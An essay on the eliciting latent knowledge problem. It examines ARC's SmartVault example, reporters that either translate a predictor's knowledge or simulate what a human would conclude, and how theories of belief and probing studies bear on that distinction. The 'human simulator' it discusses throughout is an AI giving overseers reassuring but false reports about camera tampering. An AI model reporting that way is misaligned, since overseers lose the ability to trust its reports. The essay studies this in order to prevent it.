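# Representationalist assumptions in the eliciting latent knowledge problem

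## The eliciting latent knowledge problem and three theories of belief

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe. They start from a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. They suggest that such a model may "know" things that never appear in the video it predicts, for instance that someone has tampered with the camera.

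The quotation marks around "know" are in the original, and they are warranted because, on most accounts, knowing something requires believing it, and philosophers disagree about what belief requires. Some think a belief is something stored inside the believer, which a clever enough method might read out, while others deny that beliefs are stored things at all.

### The SmartVault

The ARC report's running example is the SmartVault, a building that houses a diamond. Its sensors and actuators can stop very sophisticated thieves, but coordinating them is too complicated for the owner, who builds an AI to run them. The AI's central component, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would go on to record if the system took those actions. People judge predicted videos as good or bad, another model learns to predict their judgements,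 and a search procedure (the planner) picks actions whose predicted video scores well.

The weakness is that the planner optimises how the video looks. A plan that locks a thief out yields a video of a diamond on a pedestal, but so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. If the plan is too intricate to follow, a person judging the video cannot tell which of these happened. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any set of sensors, and they regard it as a bad sign if the owner must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

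They turn to the predictor instead. It correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft, and they reason that it could not do so unless its computation took account of the tampering. So they propose a reporter, an extra output "head" on the network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in human language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers were honest, the evaluators could reject any plan that gets a "no" without understanding how the theft worked.

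### Two reporters with the same score

Training a reporter requires labeled data, and people can only label cases they understand. The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases where a weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and visible, and hope that the reporter stays honest on harder ones.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine a test case in which the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable carries a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its "parents" (the variables with arrows into it). Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

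Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Pr(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × Pr(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Inference is using this joint distribution to compute probabilities for the unobserved variables, given the observed ones. In the test case, the predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, infers the rest, and outputs its distribution over the second part of the video. Some of its variables might concern the diamond, and others the voltage on a wire. The human watches the whole video, sees the list of actions, and then answers questions by inference in a different net with different variables.

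Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be the direct translator, which converts the values the predictor has inferred into values for the human's variables. Suppose the predictor has one variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the point that contains the diamond and works out which of the human's values that point falls under.

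The human simulator takes only the actions and the video (including the predicted part) from the predictor and feeds them into a copy of the human's net. It then answers with whatever a human would conclude from seeing them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the direct translator and the human simulator can give opposite answers. Suppose a human looks at an innocent-seeming list of actions and gives a 99% chance that the diamond stays put, and only a 5% chance that the camera would still show the diamond if it were gone. After a video in which the diamond is plainly visible, the human's probability that it is there rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05), or about 99.95%. But the predictor's net includes a fact about transistors that no human has discovered, which implies that these actions corrupt the camera's memory, and it gives a 97% chance that the diamond is gone. Asked whether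 the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". In a training case where the weak AI lets a thief walk out in full view of the camera, the predictor's net and the human's net both make theft almost certain, so both reporters answer "no".

If the human labels contain no errors, the two reporters give the same answers on the training data and get the same loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The loss therefore doesn't determine which reporter training will find. If the labels contain human errors, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces them.

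In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this worry and proved theorems about it. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, and call an answer honest if it gives the most probable value under that model, given what the agent observes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, any training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

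The theorems don't rule out training methods that use more than behaviour. They also make a large simplification, which Friedl and colleagues acknowledge, by assuming that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the true one and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously. When ARC announced the 2021 report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's, and assuming shared variables removes that difficulty.

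### Worst cases, and the game of builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally". SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters in training. In their report, "worst case" means that the method must work on any network that training could plausibly produce, not just on the networks people have today. The method must also add only a little to the computation needed to train the predictor.

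Their reason is that a method suited to roughly human-level AI might fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning or time to replace it. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, because one can test ideas on paper against very simple imaginary predictors.

The testing takes the form of a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
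2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside and how the people labelling the data reason.
3. The builder says what the desired reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training might produce.
5. The builder can ask for more detail and argue that the scenario is inconsistent or implausible.

If the builder's objection succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. The builder can't defend a strategy by pointing out that real networks are messier than Bayes nets, because a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is possible and a worst-case method must work on it too.

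In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people watching, and then label the data. The operator knows which of a hundred software weaknesses the plan exploits, but an observer may never think of it, so a reporter that imitates the observer will get some answers wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human net, in effect checking all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels but still misses an attack that depends on physics absent from the human net.

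Later the builder tries to penalise complicated reporters, arguing that a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning while a translator needs only a dictionary. The breaker responds by making the predictor's net enormous. Past some size, the dictionary is more complicated than the model of human reasoning, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew the answer was wrong. Christiano and colleagues keep the questions simple so that the breaker can argue this, and they call the restricted problem "narrow" elicitation. They offer informal criteria for knowledge without claiming to define it. The third condition is needed because a wrong answer might otherwise only show that the predictor had made a mistake, in which case there would have been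 nothing latent to elicit.

### Three theories of belief

A woman sincerely says that the footbridge near her house is safe. She can cite the inspection reports, and she would bet money on it. But she has never crossed the bridge, and she walks an extra mile each day to avoid it. Does she believe that the bridge is safe?

Philosophers have argued at length about cases like hers. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, discusses a person with a phobia of heights who says a glass walkway is safe but refuses to step onto it. The proposed verdicts are that such a person believes it is safe, believes it is not, shifts between the two, believes both, or is somewhere in between. Albahari thinks different cases deserve different verdicts. For ELK, the verdict matters less than what would make it correct, and there are three main positions on that question.

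Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal state that carries that content and plays the right role, which means, roughly, that the person can use the state when drawing conclusions and making plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view; Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske are among its best-known defenders. On this view, whether the woman believes the bridge is safe depends on what is in her head. She may have a stored representation that it is safe, which she retrieves when she argues about it, and another that it is dangerous, which guides what she does when she gets near it. A representationalist can then say that she believes both.

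For dispositionalists, to believe something is to be disposed to act, infer and respond in the ways typical of that belief. In the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example, a person who believes the ice is thin will say so, but will also skate warily and warn other people. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, compares believing to having a personality trait, which can be a matter of degree, whatever mechanism underlies it. The woman is disposed to assert and to argue, but not to walk across. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, holds that in such a case one should neither ascribe the belief nor deny it. A careful speaker will only describe which dispositions she has.

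Interpretationism, associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is the view that a system has whatever beliefs the best overall interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. An interpreter looks for the set of beliefs and desires that makes most sense of everything the woman says and does. Perhaps she thinks the bridge is safe but is terrified of heights, or perhaps she thinks it is dangerous but wants to seem sensible. If she also avoids balconies that everyone agrees are safe, the first interpretation is better. Two incompatible interpretations could also fit everything she does or would do equally well. Davidson and Dennett accept that in some such cases there may be no fact about which is right.

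The theories do not correspond neatly to different verdicts about what a system believes. Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists should allow for in-between beliefs too, since an internal state may play only part of the role that belief requires. The important difference here is where one must look for evidence of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that interpretationism and the behavioural kinds of dispositionalism require no particular internal structure. A representationalist has to examine the system's internal states.

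### Content and vehicle

Someone who can inspect a network's internal states must still work out what they represent. *Use and usability* (2026) takes as its starting point that a representation is an internal state that has meaning or stands in for something. Philosophers call the state itself the vehicle, which in a neural network might be a pattern of activations, or list of numbers. They call what the state is about its content, for example that the diamond has gone. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in the space of activations and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. Finding the vehicles is a separate task from working out their contents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that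 how a physical or computational state comes to have any content is a central problem in the philosophy of mind.

This problem is easy to miss in the Bayes net test case because Christiano and colleagues say what the variables mean when they describe the net. A trained network has no such labels. The direct translator needs functions that map the predictor's variables to the human's, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot specify these functions precisely, or even say why one should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that each net predicts well because it corresponds in some real way to the world, so one could translate from the predictor's net to reality and from reality to the human's net. They think it is enough for their purposes that the right translation is clear in some simple cases.

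Much writing on ELK still treats the predictor's knowledge as an inner fact to be extracted. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the hypothesis that a model has internal features that track the truth while its outputs suit the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues try to avoid the philosophical dispute, but their definition of honesty still requires a fact about what the agent believes. A representationalist expects to find that fact in the vehicles inside the network and their contents. For a dispositionalist, it is a fact about what the system would do across many circumstances, and no single internal state need correspond to it. An interpretationist holds that it depends on the best interpretation of the system's behaviour, and that sometimes there is no such fact. The three theories therefore disagree about whether the predictor contains anything for a direct translator to translate.

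## What the problem statement means by "knows"

An appendix to the ARC report states the problem without the SmartVault, for any model trained on a task such as predicting video. Christiano and colleagues want an altered version of the model that has the same inputs and outputs but can also answer questions in natural language. It should take about the same resources to train as the original, run about as fast, and get a similar loss when it isn't asked a question. When it is asked one, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer.

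This standard is lenient in some ways. The answers need not be true, since the predictor may be mistaken. Because of the word "unambiguously", an answer also passes if people could reasonably doubt that the model knew better. Taken literally, the standard would force anyone who thinks video predictors have no beliefs to say that the human simulator already solves ELK, since a model that knows nothing can't knowingly give a worse answer. Yet the human simulator could still report that a missing diamond is in place.

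Christiano and colleagues call what counts as knowing the meat of the problem statement, and say that they have no formal definition of it. They expect to recognise the clear cases when they see them. They would regard it as progress if research ever reached the point where people could argue about whether a model really knew. They list seven features that together strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave.

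### Seven signs of knowledge

Suppose an innocent-looking plan corrupts the camera's memory, a thief takes the diamond, and the predicted video still shows the diamond. Someone asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and the model answers "yes". The seven features apply to this answer as follows.

1. The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, both here and in every relevant training example. It is if the thief has run off with the diamond. If someone has spent many years swapping its carbon atoms for new ones, the question is much less clear.
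2. The two answers are very different. "Yes" and "no" are, when the diamond is across town. Two estimates of its position that differ by less than the uncertainty in either are not.
3. The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand. People know that a diamond in front of a working camera will appear in the picture. They needn't understand everything else that affects the picture, such as the fault in the camera's memory.
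4. The AI understands how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about diamonds in real and hypothetical cases. It would also answer correctly whenever people could work out the truth, provided that correct answers lowered its loss. When a clumsy thief walks out in front of a working camera, it says "no".
5. The fact matters to the original task. While the camera works, a video that scores well if the diamond is there will score badly if the diamond has gone.
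6. Some feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and that correlation is causally responsible for a lower loss. Perhaps one pattern of activations appears when the diamond is in place and another when it is not, and the predictions would get worse if someone scrambled them.
7. The same feature helps on this particular input. Because of it, the AI's output gets a much lower loss in the real world, where "no" is right, than it would in some counterfactual situation where "yes" was the better answer.

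Whether criteria 1 to 3 are met depends on the question, the answers and the world, not on the AI's inner workings. Criterion 4 is dispositional, so one can test it by asking questions. Meeting it rules out misunderstanding as an explanation for the model's answers, but it does not separate an honest reporter from a dishonest one, because the direct translator and the human simulator both satisfy it. Criterion 5 is about the task. Only criteria 6 and 7 require anything inside the AI, and a representationalist would look at those first. Even these require less than most representationalists do. A "feature of the computation" could be almost anything, and a state can be correlated with a fact without being about it, just as wet pavements are correlated with umbrellas but are not about them.

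Christiano and colleagues say that they don't offer these features as necessary for knowledge. They then imagine a model that has all seven features but intuitively doesn't know, which would show that the features are not *sufficient*. The list is therefore best read as evidence of knowledge, and they say that for now "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

Evidence like this is enough for the breaker, who needs only one clear failure to defeat a training strategy, but it is less useful to a builder who wants to show that a strategy never fails. If a model can know something without having all seven features, checking for them will miss some cases in which the model gives an answer it knows is worse.

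### What a correct prediction shows

The criteria are useful only if the predictor knows something. Christiano and colleagues infer that it does because it correctly predicts the false picture. Three simple plans test that inference.

| Plan | Diamond | Camera | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the thief out | stays | works | shows a diamond |
| Let the thief in openly | goes | works | shows an empty pedestal |
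| Let the thief in and corrupt the camera | goes | shows a false picture | shows a diamond |

A predictor that gets all three videos right must have different internal states for the open theft and the hidden one. If the states were the same, its output would be the same too, and one of the predictions would be wrong. So the argument shows at least that something inside the predictor differs between thefts that corrupt the camera and thefts that don't.

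But the owner needs to tell the hidden theft from the lockout, and those two plans produce the same video. The predictor can predict these videos correctly without distinguishing the plans. It could use a crude rule that the pedestal will keep looking as it does now, except in open thefts. That rule predicts the video of the hidden theft correctly without representing any tampering.

One reply draws on Christiano and colleagues' discussion of which questions matter most, where they point out that a faked scene could look like almost anything and looks normal only because someone worked hard to make it so. A predictor would have trouble using a crude rule to forecast many kinds of fakery correctly, including botched attempts, and tracking the faker's work might be the only practical way. The inference is therefore much stronger for a predictor with a long record on varied tampering than for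 a single correct video. How strong it can get in general depends on theorems about whether prediction requires a world model.

Criterion 7 has the same difficulty. Suppose that in the hidden theft example the diamond had stayed on the pedestal. The camera would have shown a diamond whether or not anyone had corrupted it, so the predicted video would have scored about as well as it actually did, apart from any small details in which the false picture differs from a real one. The report's own central example therefore doesn't meet criterion 7, or barely meets it.

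It comes back if one asks instead whether the camera is showing what is in the room. If nobody had corrupted the camera, the video would have shown the theft, and the prediction of an undisturbed diamond would have scored badly. Christiano and colleagues say their core interest is the causal history behind a reassuring picture, and the criteria suit the question about the camera better than they suit "Where is the diamond?" A truthful "no" about the camera would be reason enough to reject the plan, but it wouldn't tell the owner whether the diamond was gone.

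### Four assumptions

The talk of latent knowledge relies on four assumptions about the predictor. Christiano and colleagues do not list these assumptions and are more committed to some than to others.

*Existence* is the assumption that some internal feature carries the fact. Christiano and colleagues assert this for tampering, as an intuition backed by the argument from prediction. In their Bayes net test case, they say more firmly that the tampering must somehow be reflected in the probabilities the net infers. They assume little about the feature's form. Earlier work on ontology identification, which they credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relied on a stronger assumption that the inside of a predictor would resemble a "world model". Christiano and colleagues expect a realistic predictor to be messier. It may use shortcuts, keep different models for different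 situations, or learn some things while it runs.

*Independence* is the assumption that the feature carries the fact whatever answer the reporter gives. The success condition makes no sense without it, because a model can give an answer it knows is worse only if what it knows does not depend on the answer it gives. ELK therefore needs independence in every case, even the simple ones, and the report takes it for granted. The assumption is plausible in the SmartVault example, where the reporter reads the results of a computation that the predictor has already done. It is less secure when the predictor and reporter are trained together on a modified loss, which the formal problem statement also allows, because the answers people reward could then change what the predictor computes. Attaching a different reporter after training would leave the feature as it was, but training towards different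 answers might have produced a different feature.

*Determinacy* is the assumption that the feature has one meaning. Criterion 1 requires an unambiguous interpretation of the human's words, but it leaves open what the predictor's activations mean. The Bayes net case fixes those meanings by stipulation. Christiano and colleagues are much more guarded about real networks. They mention the risk of finding a neuron that represents "a human thinks there is a diamond" rather than the diamond itself, and suggest that the neuron's relations to other neurons might settle which of the two it represents. In the hard cases, where a human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, they warn that a reporter could essentially make up the structure people are looking for. They need determinacy for their test case but leave open whether it holds elsewhere, including whether two rival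 translations of one predictor could be equally good.

*Translatability* is the assumption that each variable in the human's model is a function of the predictor's variables. Of its assumptions, the problem statement comes closest to rejecting this one, since it gives no general argument for it and relies on cases where the right translation is obvious.

One such case uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor models every cell, while the humans see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. To explain the changing counts, the humans have come up with a short list of objects, including one that consists of five live cells and moves diagonally. The predictor has no variable for that object, but one can look for the pattern among its cells, so it is clear what an honest reporter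 should say. If someone solved ELK for cases like this, Christiano and colleagues would then look for cases where the honest answer wasn't clear.

Translatability also has to mean more than its wording suggests. The human simulator's answers are functions of the predictor's variables too, because it computes them from the actions and the video, which are among those variables. The existence of such functions therefore does not make a translation honest. The direct translator needs functions that preserve what the predictor has inferred about the world, and this presupposes a fact about what the predictor's other variables mean. A useful form of translatability therefore depends on determinacy.

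### Definitions from physics and philosophy

A good definition of knowledge might make the seven criteria unnecessary. Six months before the ARC report, Flint (2021) was looking for a definition in terms of physics in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. Flint wanted to be able to examine a region of matter and tell whether knowledge was accumulating there, without first assuming that the region contained an agent with beliefs.

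A chart can be knowledge of a coastline without resembling it, because someone can store the chart in a computer's memory, where the memory cells look nothing like a coast. Resemblance is an obvious candidate for what makes a chart knowledge only when the chart is drawn, since a drawn chart has the coastline's shape.

Mutual information copes better with the stored chart. It measures how much one learns about one thing by learning the state of another:

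I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If X is the state of the memory and Y is the shape of the coast, then I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which learning the memory's state reduces uncertainty about the coast. It is zero if the two are unrelated, but it is hardly ever zero. Light that bounces off the diamond hits the vault's walls as well as the camera, and leaves microscopic traces on the walls that depend on where the diamond was. By this definition, the walls know about the diamond. Flint also objects that mutual information doesn't distinguish raw sensor data from a useful model built from that data.

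That leads to the idea that knowledge shows in action. Flint describes a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At first the computer would do about equally well wherever the satellite was. As observations come in, it commits to an estimate of the satellite's position, and in the end it will do well if that estimate is right and badly otherwise.

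One way to measure this is to let a self-driving go-kart approach a right-hand bend, then magically replace the bend with a left-hand one at the last moment. A kart that plans its turn from camera images will drive worse than if the bend had been left-hand all along, and the size of the difference shows how much it had learned about the right-hand bend. A kart that simply drives straight until it hits a wall will do the same in both cases. Adding a hard drive that records everything its sensors detect doesn't change how it drives, so the test correctly doesn't count the recordings as knowledge.

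Flint then rejects this definition as well, using the example of a ship whose crew draws an accurate chart of a coast. The ship sinks before anybody uses the chart, so no action ever depends on it, yet it would be strange to deny that the chart was knowledge. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner suggests that people call it knowledge because they expect charts to be legible to somebody. If so, one can't tell whether a thing contains knowledge without also considering who might read it.

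The ELK criteria combine the two ideas. Like mutual information, they require an internal feature to correlate with the fact. Like the go-kart test, they hold the system's behaviour fixed, change the world, and check whether the behaviour would now do worse. Together these requirements exclude the vault's walls, since the traces in them don't lower anyone's loss. But they also exclude the lost chart, because it goes unused. They would likewise exclude the predictor's information if it kept track of the diamond during the hidden theft, when the video no longer depends on where the diamond is. The owner would want to elicit that information, but criterion 7 doesn't count it as knowledge because the predictor doesn't use it on this input.

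### Tracking the truth

Abram Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, approaches the same gap from philosophy and borrows an account of knowledge from Robert Nozick. On that account, a person knows something if four conditions hold:

- it is true;
- the person believes it;
- if it were not true, the person would not believe it;
- if it were true, the person would believe it.

Nozick read "if it were not true" as a counterfactual, and Demski argues that this gives the wrong result for ELK. If a predictor sees someone push the first domino in a long row and knows that nothing will interfere, it surely knows that the last domino will fall. But if someone were to hold up the last domino, the predictor would have the same evidence and would still expect it to fall, so by the counterfactual test it didn't know in the original case either.

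Demski therefore replaces the counterfactual with conditional probability. The test is then how often the predictor expects the last domino to fall in cases where it stays up. The last domino usually stays up because nobody pushed the first one or because there was a gap in the row, and the forecast will reflect that, so the predictor passes. Criterion 7 also uses a counterfactual, but the domino example is not a problem for it. Under that criterion, the predictor's actual output is scored as if the last domino had stayed up, and a forecast of a fall would have scored badly.

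Two of Nozick's conditions, truth and belief, then can't be used, because people can't check the truth of the claims that matter most, and finding out what the predictor believes is the problem that ELK was meant to solve. That leaves a correlation between a fact and the reporter's statement of it. Demski holds that a high correlation is both necessary and sufficient for trusting the reporter, but warns that a correlation in training may not last once the system is in use. The human simulator is the obvious example.

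In a sense, this changes the subject, because a reporter that secretly got its answers from a guard inside the vault would track the truth perfectly without eliciting anything from the predictor. The owner might not care, but the change avoids the question of what the predictor believes only by relying on a correlation between the reporter's answers and the truth, which nobody can measure in the cases that matter.

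Demski also tries out a theory of meaning along these lines, on which a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks whether the event happens. He says this theory doesn't allow statements to be specific, and links each one to a cloud of probabilities. A feature that tracked the diamond closely, and human opinion about the diamond almost as closely, would to some extent mean both, so meaning would be determinate only to a degree, at best.

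### Five tests for a language model

The most systematic comparison of definitions of knowledge concerns language models. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five accounts from philosophy, turned each into conditions that a model might meet, and asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, how much they agreed with each account.

| Account of knowledge | What the model must do or have | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
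|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Be confident of a truth, believe all that follows from it, and believe nothing that implies its denial | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Be confident of a truth for reasons that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | Include the claim in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | Be confident of a truth purely because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
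| Predictive accuracy | Probably have true beliefs about the claim and the relevant things it implies | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Fierro and colleagues show that whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. On the true-belief account, this contradiction means the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. On the predictive account it does know that they are mammals, because the rule that mammals don't lay eggs is right most of the time. It also counts as knowing it on the justified-true-belief account, because it could explain step by step why platypuses are classed as mammals despite their oddities.

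The respondents also disagreed about whether language models know things. Among the philosophers, 11% said that the models know things now and 24% said that they could in theory, compared with 34% and 55% of the computer scientists. These figures reflect how two professions use the word "know", and Fierro and colleagues concede that their wording may have discouraged some respondents from accepting the predictive account. For ELK, it seems better to ask which notion of knowledge is relevant to reducing the risks from AI, as Demski does in reply to a commenter.

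The platypus tests have a serious weakness in this respect. They all infer what the model knows from what it says, so they don't provide independent evidence of its knowledge. The human simulator would do well on them. Its answers about the vault would be confident and about as consistent as a human's beliefs, and it could support them with reasons that a human would accept. Its only failure would be to give false answers about a hidden theft, which nobody asking the questions could check.

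Fierro and colleagues do suggest some tests of a model's internals. For the virtue account, they propose training a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input) to see whether a model can tell reliable training data from unreliable data. The "knowledge bank" account would suit ELK best, since a reporter could look up what the model knows about the diamond. When Fierro and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024, they knew of nobody who had found a knowledge bank in a language model.

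## The case that knowledge is an internal representation

Someone who watches a thief take the diamond and then says "I saw nothing" is lying, because they believe one thing and say another. If the thief had slipped past unseen, the same words would have been honest. Representationalists analyse the predictor in the same way. They hold that knowing the diamond is gone is one state of the system and saying so is another, and that either can occur without the other. On this view, the system is honest when what it says matches what its internal state represents.

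If knowledge is an internal representation, either a direct translator or a human simulator could be attached to the same predictor, and only the translator's answers would depend on that representation in the right way. A dishonest reporter would also differ from an honest one attached to an ignorant predictor, because the ignorant predictor would lack the representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model trained only to predict could still know things, because a system's goal is distinct from its way of reaching that goal. They are answering the common objection that prediction is all such a model does. Natural selection favoured humans for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, yet humans track the truth about many things. A model trained to predict video might likewise track thefts because that improves its predictions.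 Whether it does is an empirical question, and answering it requires knowing when an internal state counts as a belief.

### Four standards for a belief

Decision theorists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices, for instance by offering them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt this would work for language models, which can't collect winnings and do little except produce text. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model. So Herrmann and Levinstein look there for a representation of truth, meaning a way the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark to work out its output.

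They propose four standards that such a representation should meet: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They have language models in mind, but the standards also apply to a pattern of activations in the vault's predictor that someone suspects means "the diamond is gone".

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. Someone interpreting an unknown language would likewise start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, without assuming the same about monetary policy. In the vault example, researchers would stage thefts in full view of the camera and check that the pattern appears when the diamond is taken and not otherwise. But a pattern that meant "a person watching would think the diamond is gone" would pass the same check.

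Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If the pattern gives a 97% chance that the diamond is gone, the reading for "the diamond is still in the vault" should be about 3%, and rewording a claim should not change its reading. The same method should work on compound claims, such as "the diamond is gone and the camera is working". Checking coherence does not require knowing where the diamond is, so the standard can be applied to hidden thefts too. However, it is a weak standard, because a human observer's opinions about the diamond can be as coherent as the facts.

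Uniformity requires one method of decoding to work across different subjects. A pattern that indicated thefts by burglars but not by staff would do badly on this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic, and allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal, with no single representation of it. Uniformity matters a great deal for ELK because the owner wants to trust a decoder that works on visible thefts to work on thefts that nobody can check. The early evidence Herrmann and Levinstein cite is discouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

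The use standard requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it produces its output. The natural test is to change the representation and see whether the output changes. If someone overwrites "gone" with "present" during an open theft, the predicted video should show a diamond on the pedestal. In a hidden theft, the same change might not affect the video, since the camera's false picture no longer depends on where the diamond is. That needn't disqualify the representation, because the standard requires only that the model *tend* to use it.

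In the vault example, requiring that the predictor use a feature is also the standard most likely to expose the wrong one. What a human observer would think is of little help in predicting camera footage, so overwriting a "human would think it's gone" feature should leave the predicted video unchanged. Language models are harder to test this way because they learn from text that people wrote, and what people think is very useful for predicting what they write.

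### Probes that find something else

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, which Levinstein and Herrmann wrote before they proposed the four standards, examines two attempts to read a model's beliefs with probes. In one, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones, which amounts to relying on accuracy alone. The probes scored well, but none of their sentences contained "not". Herrmann and Levinstein report that adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" cut accuracy on a set of common facts from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

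The other method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, relied mainly on coherence and was also fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein trace both failures to the same problem. Any usable test set has to consist of settled facts, but many properties coincide with truth on those facts, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe that finds one of these properties can score as well as one that finds the model's beliefs. In ELK's terms, such a probe may have found a human simulator.

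None of this shows that the models lacked beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't draw that conclusion. One reply is to build better test sets, in which truth is separated from the properties that usually correlate with it. That is easy for negation but much harder for the other properties. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with role-play. They had three language models adopt characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and ran eight published lie-detection probes on the 8,916 responses they collected. Many of the probes failed, particularly at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers given in the same character.

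The probes may have failed because they learned something that merely accompanies truth in ordinary text. Alternatively, a model playing a conspiracy theorist may represent both what the character believes and what is true, so it is unclear whose belief a probe should report. A predictor that models a human watching the vault could raise the same question.

### What a complete reading would include

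Even a perfect probe for truth would detect only one kind of state. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) calls for a method that recovers a system's propositional attitudes, which are relations to propositions such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be so. His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. The log might record that a chess program has the goal of winning and gives a certain move an 80% chance of achieving it.

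A list of the concepts active in a network would not show what the system believes. If "diamond" and "gone" are both active, the system might be representing that the diamond is gone or that it is not. Even if the proposition is clear, the system might believe it, aim at it, or be supposing it to see what would follow. Supposition matters in the SmartVault because the planner submits plans that nobody has carried out. When the predictor works out that such a plan would lead to the diamond's loss, the diamond is still on its pedestal, and the owner needs to learn that it *would* be gone. A reporter that mistook the supposition for a belief would wrongly say that the diamond is already gone.

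Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat might have. This leaves open how a state gets its content. Most theories appeal to one or both of two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which might be those of evolution or training. According to the use principle, its content depends on the processing and behaviour it drives. The information principle seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle often leaves content indeterminate. Chalmers reports that philosophers increasingly combine the two. The sixth ELK criterion also combines them.

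An experiment with the board game Othello tested both whether a network's activations correlate with the state of the board and whether they affect its moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game, then trained probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. The probes succeeded, but this showed only a correlation. When the researchers then altered the activations so that a black tile read as a white one, the network made moves more suited to a white tile on that square. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence that the network represents the board. It is also the best reply to the objection about truth probes, because one would not expect altering a mere correlate of the tile's colour to change the moves in that way.

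The experimenters could train those probes because they knew where every tile was. Chalmers considers the need for the right answers and for a separate probe for each proposition to be general weaknesses of probing.

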